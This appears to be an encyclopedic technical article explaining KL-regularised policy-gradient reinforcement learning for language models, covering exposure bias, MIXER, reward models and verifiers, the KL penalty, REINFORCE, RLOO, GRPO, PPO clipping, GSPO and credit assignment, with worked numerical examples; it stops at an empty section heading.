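# KL-regularised policy-gradient reinforcement learning for text generation

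## Why train a text generator by reinforcement learning?

KL-regularised policy-gradient reinforcement learning is a method for training language models. The model generates a complete text in response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives that text one number, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring texts more probable. A penalty, the "KL" in the name, grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Developers apply the method to models that have already learned to imitate human writing, for example to get summaries that readers prefer or more correct answers to mathematics problems.

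In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own actions, whereas in supervised learning it learns from examples of the right action. Examples of text are plentiful, so the case for using rewards is not obvious. In the mid-2010s, that case rested on two criticisms of training on examples.

### Imitating human text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. For GPT-2, the model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained with human judgements, the list has 50,257 entries. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry as the next token. The probability of a whole text follows from the product rule, which Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, take as the starting point of their survey:

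$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer's probability is their product, 0.36. Such models are called autoregressive because each token depends on the ones before it. To generate a text, the software samples a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it samples a special end token. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token each time. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, and $\pi$ denotes the language model as a policy.

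The standard way to train such a model is maximum likelihood: adjust $\theta$ so that human-written texts become as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*$ is the human text. Every token contributes its own term, so a text of 500 tokens supplies 500 separate corrections.

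### Exposure bias

During this training, the model conditions on a human-written prefix, $y^*_{<t}$, but in use it has only its own earlier tokens. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that an early mistake can put the model in a situation it never encountered in training, where further mistakes are more likely. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch *exposure bias*.

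Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, still trains the model to imitate human text. Before each token, the model receives at random either the true previous token or one of its own, and the share of its own tokens rises during training. On image captions, this raised the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding the model only its own tokens from the start gave a score of just 11.2. Ranzato and colleagues pointed out a flaw: the target remains the human's next word even when the prefix has changed. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the next training target is "walk" again.

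Researchers disagree about how much damage exposure bias does. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argued that training on human prefixes follows directly from applying maximum likelihood to an autoregressive model, and so is not an oversight. Exposure bias arises only when the model fails to match human text perfectly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, measured the effect by giving a trained model either a human prefix or one it had generated and comparing the continuations. With prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio between the two quality scores stayed within one per cent of 1. Shuffling the words of the human prefix moved the ratio to between 1.06 and 1.10, so the measure could detect damage.

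Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used a result from imitation learning theory that bounds the total error over $T$ tokens, given an average error per token of $\epsilon$. The total lies between $T\epsilon$, when errors do not cause further errors, and $T^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. For a small GPT-2 model generating up to 512 tokens, they found that errors accumulated faster than linearly with length. The total exceeded the lower limit by 61% with greedy decoding and 39% with plain sampling. This is far below the worst case, which for texts of this length would be hundreds of times the lower limit. He and colleagues used plain sampling and shorter texts, for which Arora and colleagues' results predict less accumulation, so the two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do.

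Long chains of written reasoning have revived the question of exposure bias. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a four-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's worked solutions. The smaller model's next-token probabilities on its own solutions diverged from those on the teacher's solutions, and the divergence grew as the text got longer. This is what one would expect from exposure bias, although divergence is not the same as error. On-policy distillation, a common remedy today, needs no reward, because the student generates the text and a stronger teacher supplies a target for every token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies this method to compressed models. Exposure bias is therefore a reason to train a model on its own text, but a weaker reason to train it on scores.

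### A loss per token and a score per text

The other complaint about maximum likelihood is that it evaluates one token at a time, while users and benchmarks evaluate the finished text. Addressing this complaint does require scores. In 2015 the usual scores were two overlap metrics, BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU, the standard for translation, combines the shares of the output's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in a human reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, common in summarisation, measures overlap in the other direction, with ROUGE-2 being the share of the reference's two-word sequences that occur in the output.

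Suppose the reference headline is "greece risks bankruptcy without radical action" and a model produces "greece risks bankruptcy after warning". The output contains two of the reference's five two-word sequences, so ROUGE-2 is 0.4. If a small change to the parameters lowers the probability of "after" from 0.31 to 0.30, the likelihood changes smoothly, but the output and its score stay the same as long as "after" remains the most probable word. If another word overtakes it, the score may jump. Because the score is flat except at these jumps, it has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

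REINFORCE, Williams's 1992 algorithm, works even when the score cannot be differentiated, because it differentiates the probability of the text and needs only the value of the score. Any metric can therefore serve as the reward. However, a model that starts from random choices will almost never produce a sentence worth rewarding, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sentences. Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge within a reasonable time.

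### MIXER

MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce) is a schedule that moves a model gradually from maximum-likelihood training to REINFORCE (cross-entropy is another name for the maximum-likelihood loss). For headlines of up to 15 words, it began with 20 passes through the data under maximum likelihood alone. For the next five passes, maximum likelihood covered all but the last two words of each headline. The model generated those two itself, and the score of the finished headline determined the REINFORCE update for them. The model then generated the last four words for five passes, then the last six, and so on until it was writing the whole headline and maximum likelihood was no longer used. Throughout, a simple predictor estimated the score, and the update made word choices more probable when the actual score was above the estimate and less probable when it was below.

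Ranzato and colleagues tried this on three tasks: writing a headline from the first sentence of a news story (about 179,000 training pairs), translating German subtitles of TED talks into English (153,000 sentences) and captioning photographs (80,000 images). The table gives the test scores with greedy decoding and includes a scheduled-sampling baseline.

| Task and metric | Maximum likelihood | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
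|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation, BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captions, BLEU | 27.80 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER scored highest on all three tasks, beating maximum likelihood by one to three points. On two of them, its greedy output also beat baselines that used beam search, a slower procedure that keeps several candidate texts at once. In translation, scheduled sampling alone (the middle column) accounts for about four fifths of the improvement, so most of it may come from practice on the model's own words. In headline generation, scheduled sampling lowered the score, so the whole gain seems to come from training on the metric.

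A higher score on the metric used for training may not mean better text, and the paper contains evidence for this doubt. Training the headline-generation model on ROUGE improved its ROUGE score but lowered its score on BLEU, another measure of overlap, to 5.80, compared with 8.16 under plain maximum likelihood. Training on BLEU raised the BLEU score to 9.32. Ranzato and colleagues did not ask human readers which headlines were better.

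MIXER is now mainly of historical interest. Its models were small recurrent networks that learned a single task from scratch, so their training had to shift gradually from imitation to reward. Ziegler and colleagues started from a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters that could already write fluent English, and let it generate the whole text from the first update. They kept MIXER's practice of starting from a likelihood-trained model and giving each text a single score at the end, but took that score from a different source.

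### Three sources of reward

The rewards discussed here are all sequence-level, meaning that each complete text gets one score and its individual tokens get none. Overlap metrics, the earliest source of these rewards, measure how similar a text is to a human-written reference. This is reasonable for translation but much less so for stories or advice, where a good response may share hardly any phrases with the reference.

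Ziegler and colleagues wanted rewards for qualities that only human judgement defines, such as whether a passage is vividly descriptive. They showed people four continuations of the same text and asked for the best. They used these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each continuation $y_i$ a number $r_i$, so that $e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$ approximates the probability that a person picks it. The reward is therefore a measure of predicted human choice. A reward model greatly reduces the human labelling needed. For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough, though training then used two million generated texts. But the human choices are noisy. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and of summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

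The third source is a verifier, a program that checks the response. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the objective from the work on human preferences but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward for a correct response and zero otherwise. The function may compare a final answer with the known one, run a symbolic mathematics program or test generated code. According to *The Past Is Not Past* (2026), this had become the dominant approach by 2026. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and says the policy cannot directly manipulate them. That is a fair description of rewards based on comparing final answers, but a verifier measures only whether the response passes the check. A right answer reached by faulty reasoning receives the full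 reward, and tests of code cover only the cases included in them. Many tasks also have no exact answer to check.

In each case the number is a proxy for something else. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explicitly distinguishes the true reward function, which nobody can compute, from the proxy that training maximises instead.

### The penalty and the full objective

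A policy that maximises a proxy and nothing else may end up anywhere the proxy is high. Ziegler and colleagues expected that a model rewarded only for positive sentiment would produce incoherent text, and they added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, an idea they took from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

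$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio of $p$'s probability to $q$'s. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

Take a prompt with two possible responses, "yes" and "no". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of the policy from the reference is

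$$0.8 \log \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.376 - 0.183 = 0.193 \text{ nats.}$$

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.223, so the order matters. The penalty puts the policy first and averages over the policy's own texts, a choice known as the reverse KL divergence. (Maximum likelihood corresponds to the opposite order, with human text first.)

The full objective is to choose the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

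$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} [\, r(x, y) \,] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The objective is the average reward $r$ of the policy's responses to prompts $x$ from a collection $\mathcal{D}$, minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ penalises moving away from the reference policy more heavily. In the example, "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reference policy scores 0.5 and the policy that answers "yes" with probability 0.8 scores 0.704, while a policy that always answers "yes" scores only 0.653 because its divergence has risen to 0.693 nats. With $\beta = 0.1$, always answering "yes" scores higher than answering "yes" with probability 0.8,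 at 0.931 compared with 0.781.

The formula has remained in use as the type of reward has changed. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) states it for rewards from human annotation or from running code, and *DéjàQ* (2026) for a verifier that returns 0 or 1. The developers of some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have left out the KL term, which amounts to setting $\beta$ to zero.

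## How does one score for a whole text become a gradient?

The objective is the average reward over every text the policy might write. Training raises this average by changing the parameters $\theta$ along the gradient, the direction in which the average increases fastest. Computing the gradient exactly would require scoring far too many texts, so policy-gradient methods sample a few, score them and estimate the gradient from the scores.

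### One action per token, or one per text

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state and may earn a reward. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret et al., 2016) described caption writing in these terms. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token appended, so the transition is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. The reward is zero until the end token, when the complete text gets its score $r(x, y)$.

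In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that the intermediate states are unnecessary when only complete texts earn rewards. They treated the whole response as one action. This turns generation into a bandit problem, in which the policy receives a prompt, takes a single action and collects a single reward.

Both descriptions give the same expected reward. In the decision process, the probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the token probabilities, because every transition is certain. By the product rule, this is the probability of the text:

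$$\sum_y \Big( \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \Big)\, r(x, y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

The left side is the expected reward of the decision process, and the right side is the expected reward of the bandit. The left side does not discount later rewards, although discounting is common elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

For some models, only the bandit description is practical. Diffusion language models, for example, fill in masked positions over several passes and have no convenient next-token probabilities. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the whole text as a single action.

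### The REINFORCE gradient

In the sum above, only the policy's probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the expected reward is $\sum_y r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This still runs over all texts. Sampling can estimate it only if each term contains the probability of the text as a factor. The log-derivative trick supplies that factor. The derivative of $\log f$ is $f'/f$, so $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and therefore

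$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

This is REINFORCE, with the reward entering only as a multiplier. (The KL term needs separate care, because it contains the policy's probabilities directly.)

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a sum with one term for each token. REINFORCE multiplies every term by the same score. Each term is the gradient that maximum-likelihood training would compute if that token came from a human text, so REINFORCE amounts to maximum-likelihood training on texts the model generated, with each text weighted by its score.

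The policy from the earlier example answers "yes" or "no", with a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of "yes" through the logistic function, $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward is $p$, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. At that value, a sampled "yes" gives the estimate $1 \times (1 - p) = 0.5$, and a sampled "no" gives 0 because its reward is 0. Neither estimate equals the slope, but they average to 0.25 because both answers are equally likely.

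### Subtracting a baseline

Estimates this noisy make training slow or unstable. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward and multiply by the difference, the advantage. Rennie and colleagues gave the short proof that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

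The first step uses the log-derivative trick in reverse, and the last uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. $b$ can move outside the sum only if it does not depend on the sampled text. It may depend on the prompt or on other texts.

In the yes/no example, a baseline of 0.5 gives "yes" an advantage of 0.5 and "no" an advantage of −0.5. The estimates become $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and $-0.5 \times -0.5 = 0.25$, so either sample now gives the exact slope. In real tasks the estimates still vary from sample to sample, but a baseline close to the expected reward removes much of the noise.

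The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards, which ignores differences in difficulty between prompts. Rennie and colleagues instead used the score of the model's own greedy output for the same image, and called the method self-critical training. Training makes a sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the greedy one and less probable if it scores lower. On CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, their model scored 106.3, compared with 104.9 for MIXER and 90.9 for maximum likelihood, all with greedy decoding. Most of the improvement over maximum likelihood therefore came from training on the metric, and only a little from the new baseline. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy baseline with another and got better captions without extra computation. An algorithm called ReMax later used the greedy baseline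 for large language models, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

### Comparing responses to the same prompt

If the policy writes several responses to one prompt, each can serve as a yardstick for the others. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $k$ responses and gives each one the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

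The baseline for response $i$ is the mean reward of the other responses. The policy samples those responses independently of response $i$, so the proof above applies and the gradient estimate is unbiased.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, introduced a close relative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO compares each reward with the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

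$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that four responses to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under RLOO, the correct response has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. For each wrong response the baseline is 1/3, so the advantage is −1/3. Under GRPO, the group mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.5, gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

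GRPO's mean includes the response's own reward, which the proof does not allow, but the effect is minor. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the RLOO advantage equals $k/(k-1)$ times the difference between the response's reward and the mean of its group of $k$ responses. Using the group mean therefore shrinks the expected gradient, by a quarter in a group of four, without changing its direction.

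Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes how much weight each prompt gets. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. If only one is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 7.9, while RLOO gives it 1. If half are correct, GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of 1, while RLOO gives it about 0.51. Compared with RLOO, GRPO shifts weight towards prompts on which the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. When all responses score the same, both methods give every response an advantage of zero.

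GRPO training raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

### PPO's learned value function

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which GRPO was designed to simplify, learns its baseline. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues trained a value function $V(s_t)$ alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come from state $s_t$. In a language model, the state is a half-written response, so the baseline can change from token to token. This does not bias the gradient, because $V(s_t)$ depends on the earlier tokens and not on the token about to be chosen.

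The value function can also replace part of the reward signal. Generalised advantage estimation, the usual method, starts from the change in prediction at each step, $\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and adds up the later changes with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token (leaving out discounting):

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

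Suppose the value function predicts 0.3 before a token and 0.6 after it, and the finished text then scores 0. With $\lambda = 0$, the token's advantage is the second prediction minus the first, or 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final score minus the first prediction, or −0.3. A low $\lambda$ gives less noisy estimates, but errors in the value function bias them.

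The value function is typically another network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* gave the memory and computation this requires as a reason for dropping the value function. It added that rewarding only the last token makes it hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that there is no established best practice for learning value functions from language models.

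Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether PPO's additions were worth including. They trained Pythia and Llama models of about seven billion parameters on summarisation and dialogue, using reward models trained on human preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4, used in place of human judges, chose the trained model's response over one from the dataset.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
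|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient per token, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Plain REINFORCE beat PPO in every column, and RLOO did better still but needed more sampling. The reward also rose steadily with $\lambda$ and was highest at $\lambda = 1$, so in this setting bias in the value function did more harm than noise did. Ahmadian and colleagues argued that this is because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, which makes its gradients much less noisy than those of a policy starting from random behaviour.

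The second and third rows are close, as expected of two methods whose gradients have the same average. The PPO results are harder to interpret. In the Llama dialogue runs, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so a badly tuned run may explain part of the gap. The experiment also differs from current common practice, in which reasoning models write thousands of tokens. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that both families remain in use.

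### Reusing old samples

REINFORCE requires texts from the current policy, so every update makes the existing samples slightly out of date. Generating new ones is slow because a long response must be produced one token at a time, however many processors are available. Developers therefore often sample a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the policy after each one, which makes training off-policy from the second mini-batch on.

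Importance sampling corrects for the difference by weighting each text by an importance ratio, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\, r(x, y) \,] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[ \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x, y) \right]$$

Suppose the old policy answered "yes" half the time and the current one answers "yes" 80% of the time. A "yes" sampled from the old policy then has a weight of 1.6, and a "no" has a weight of 0.4. If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, the weighted average reward is $0.5 \times 1.6 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0 = 0.8$, which is the current policy's expected reward.

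This exact correction is close to useless for long texts because the ratio is a product over all tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 5% more probable, the text's ratio is about 39 billion, and that text outweighs the rest of the batch.

PPO instead gives each token its own ratio, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, and limits the effect of large changes by clipping. For each token it maximises

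$$\min\big( \rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1 - \epsilon, 1 + \epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t \big)$$

where clip replaces any value outside the range by the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum keeps the gradient alive in the opposite case. If a token with a positive advantage has become *less* probable, the update can still correct the mistake. Clipping restrains movement away from the policy that wrote the current batch, whereas the KL penalty in the objective restrains movement away from the fixed reference policy.

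Schulman and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Reusing samples without clipping or a KL penalty gave an average of −0.39. A very low score on one task pulled this average down. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ gave 0.82, and the best variant with a KL penalty towards the old policy gave 0.74.

The usefulness of clipping in language models depends on how much developers reuse their samples. *DeepSeekMath* includes clipping in its GRPO formula but reports only one update per batch, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it did no harm.

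Large vocabularies also expose a weakness in the clipping rule. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes to a policy. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although hardly any probability has moved. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves about nineteen times as much, yet its ratio of 0.808 can pass unclipped. Qi and colleagues instead limited an estimate of how far the whole next-token distribution had moved. In their tests on competition mathematics, this made training more stable than with GRPO and gave better final results.

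### Why ratios for single tokens can stand in for the whole text

Replacing the text's ratio with separate token ratios changes the objective, and the exact importance-sampling identity no longer holds. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, showed when the substitution is justified. Write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small. Multiplying out the text's ratio gives

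$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \delta_t) = 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t + \text{products of two or more } \delta\text{s}$$

Dropping the products leaves a sum of token ratios plus a constant. After multiplication by the reward, its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[ r(x, y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

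which is REINFORCE with each token weighted by its own ratio. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the sequence-level one. The two gradients agree exactly when the current and sampling policies are identical, and stay close while the dropped products are small.

The approximation can be inaccurate even when each token's probability changes only slightly, because a long text has many tokens. If each token has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio for a 100-token text is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. For 1,000 tokens, the true ratio is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. The discrepancy is larger in the gradient, where the exact formula weights every token by 2.72 and the approximate one by 1.001. PPO's clipping does not correct this error, because a ratio of 1.001 is well inside the usual clipping range.

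Qi and colleagues derived the error exactly and bounded it. In one of their bounds, the guaranteed improvement is the approximate gain minus $2\xi T(T-1) D^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute terms and $D$ is the largest amount of probability that moves at any single step. With a maximum reward of 1, a length of $T = 1{,}000$ tokens and $D = 0.001$, the subtracted term is about 2, which is larger than any possible improvement. This bound covers the worst case, so it does not predict failure, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the text gets longer.

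The policies can differ even before the first update. Large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and numerical differences between them give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. Zheng, Lin and colleagues studied both this mismatch and the staleness of samples in a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, using responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Such a model activates only some of its sub-networks for each token, so a small numerical difference can also change which ones run.

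With fresh samples for every update, plain policy-gradient training with a token-level correction for the mismatch was the most stable method, and removing the correction caused rapid collapse. When each batch was split into two or more mini-batches, training without clipping collapsed early. Stable training also required keeping the choice of sub-networks fixed during the updates. Ahmadian and colleagues' finding on clipping was different, but their responses were short and their policies changed slowly, so the approximation was unlikely to fail.

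### GSPO's length-normalised ratio

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole text but keeps it from exploding with length. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, a paper from the same team at Alibaba some months earlier, argued that a correction should apply to the same unit as the reward. They replaced the token ratios with their geometric mean:

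$$s(\theta) = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/T} = \exp\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \rho_t \right)$$

GSPO combines this ratio with GRPO's advantages and clips the response as a unit, so either all of its tokens contribute to the gradient or none do. Zheng, Liu and colleagues set the clipping range to between 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for their GRPO baseline. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, $s$ is also 1.001, which is above GSPO's upper limit but well within GRPO's range. If the response has a positive advantage, GSPO therefore drops it, whereas GRPO would train on every token. GSPO's upper limit corresponds to an unnormalised ratio of about 1.49 for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 55 for one of 10,000, so the rule allows larger increases in the whole text's probability as length increases.

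In tests on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO with the same amount of computing, although it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. GSPO also trained stably without the fixed choice of sub-networks that GRPO needed. Ou and colleagues provide separate evidence for the normalisation from their diffusion models, where the unnormalised ratio became so large or small that they judged it unusable. Dividing its logarithm by the length made training work.

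The gain may come more from the clipping than from using the ratio as a weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared a GSPO-style method with a version that kept the clipping but removed the importance weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is plausible because GSPO's clipping range is so narrow that most unclipped responses have weights very close to 1.

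GSPO's normalisation also changes the objective. The exponent $1/T$ puts a factor of $1/T$ in front of the gradient, so each token of a long response counts for less than a token of a short one. GRPO's formula contains the same factor. Zheng, Lin and colleagues later pointed out that dividing by length breaks the first-order approximation to the expected reward. When they added length normalisation to their token-level method, training remained stable but performance was worse. They did not test GSPO itself, which also divides its advantages by the group's standard deviation.

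GSPO was still a starting point for new work in late 2026. *Glasseek* (2026), a method for training search agents, bases its objective on GSPO. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO often needs clipping so conservative that it slows learning, and proposes a hybrid of token and sequence ratios. *HISPO* (2026) aims for a level between token and sequence by dividing each response into segments.

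## What is lost when the score comes only at the end?

A sequence-level reward measures how good a text is, but does not identify which tokens made it good or bad. Working that out is called credit assignment. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO instead multiply the gradient of every token in a text by the same number. This still gives the right update on average, but the update from a single text can make some bad tokens more likely or some good ones less likely.

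### A two-token example

Suppose a text has two tokens, each either "a" or "b", and the policy chooses both uniformly at random. The text "ab" gets a reward of 1, and the other three texts get 0. With the average reward of 0.25 as the baseline, the advantage is 0.75 for "ab" and −0.25 for each of the others.

If the policy writes "aa", the update lowers the probability of both tokens, although the first was correct. This error averages out over many samples. A text that begins with "a" is equally likely to have an advantage of 0.75 or −0.25, so a first "a" receives +0.25 on average. This is its true advantage, because choosing "a" raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5.

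Scoring only at the end makes the gradient estimate noisy. Suppose one parameter sets the probability of a first "a" through the logistic function, as in the yes/no example. The exact slope of the expected reward is then 0.125. The text "ab" gives an estimate of 0.375, "aa" gives −0.125, and "ba" and "bb" give 0.125 each. The estimates average to the exact slope, but their standard deviation is 0.18, which is larger than the slope. If the update used the first token's true advantage, every draw would give exactly 0.125.

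Longer texts make the problem worse, partly because success can become rarer. If only one of the 1,024 possible ten-token texts earns the reward, training on 511 of the 512 texts with the right first token makes that token less likely. The standard deviation is now about 32 times the slope.

Longer responses also make the gradient noisier, even when the success rate stays the same, because each extra token adds its own random variation, multiplied by the shared score. *VL Norm* (2025) approximates the variance of the gradient as proportional to response length, and measurements on 128 responses fit this approximation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes REINFORCE's high variance to giving every token the same return. Responses have become much longer in recent years. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, school-level word problems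 take about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. If variance is proportional to length, it is about 46 times as large for the longer responses.

### The peakiness effect

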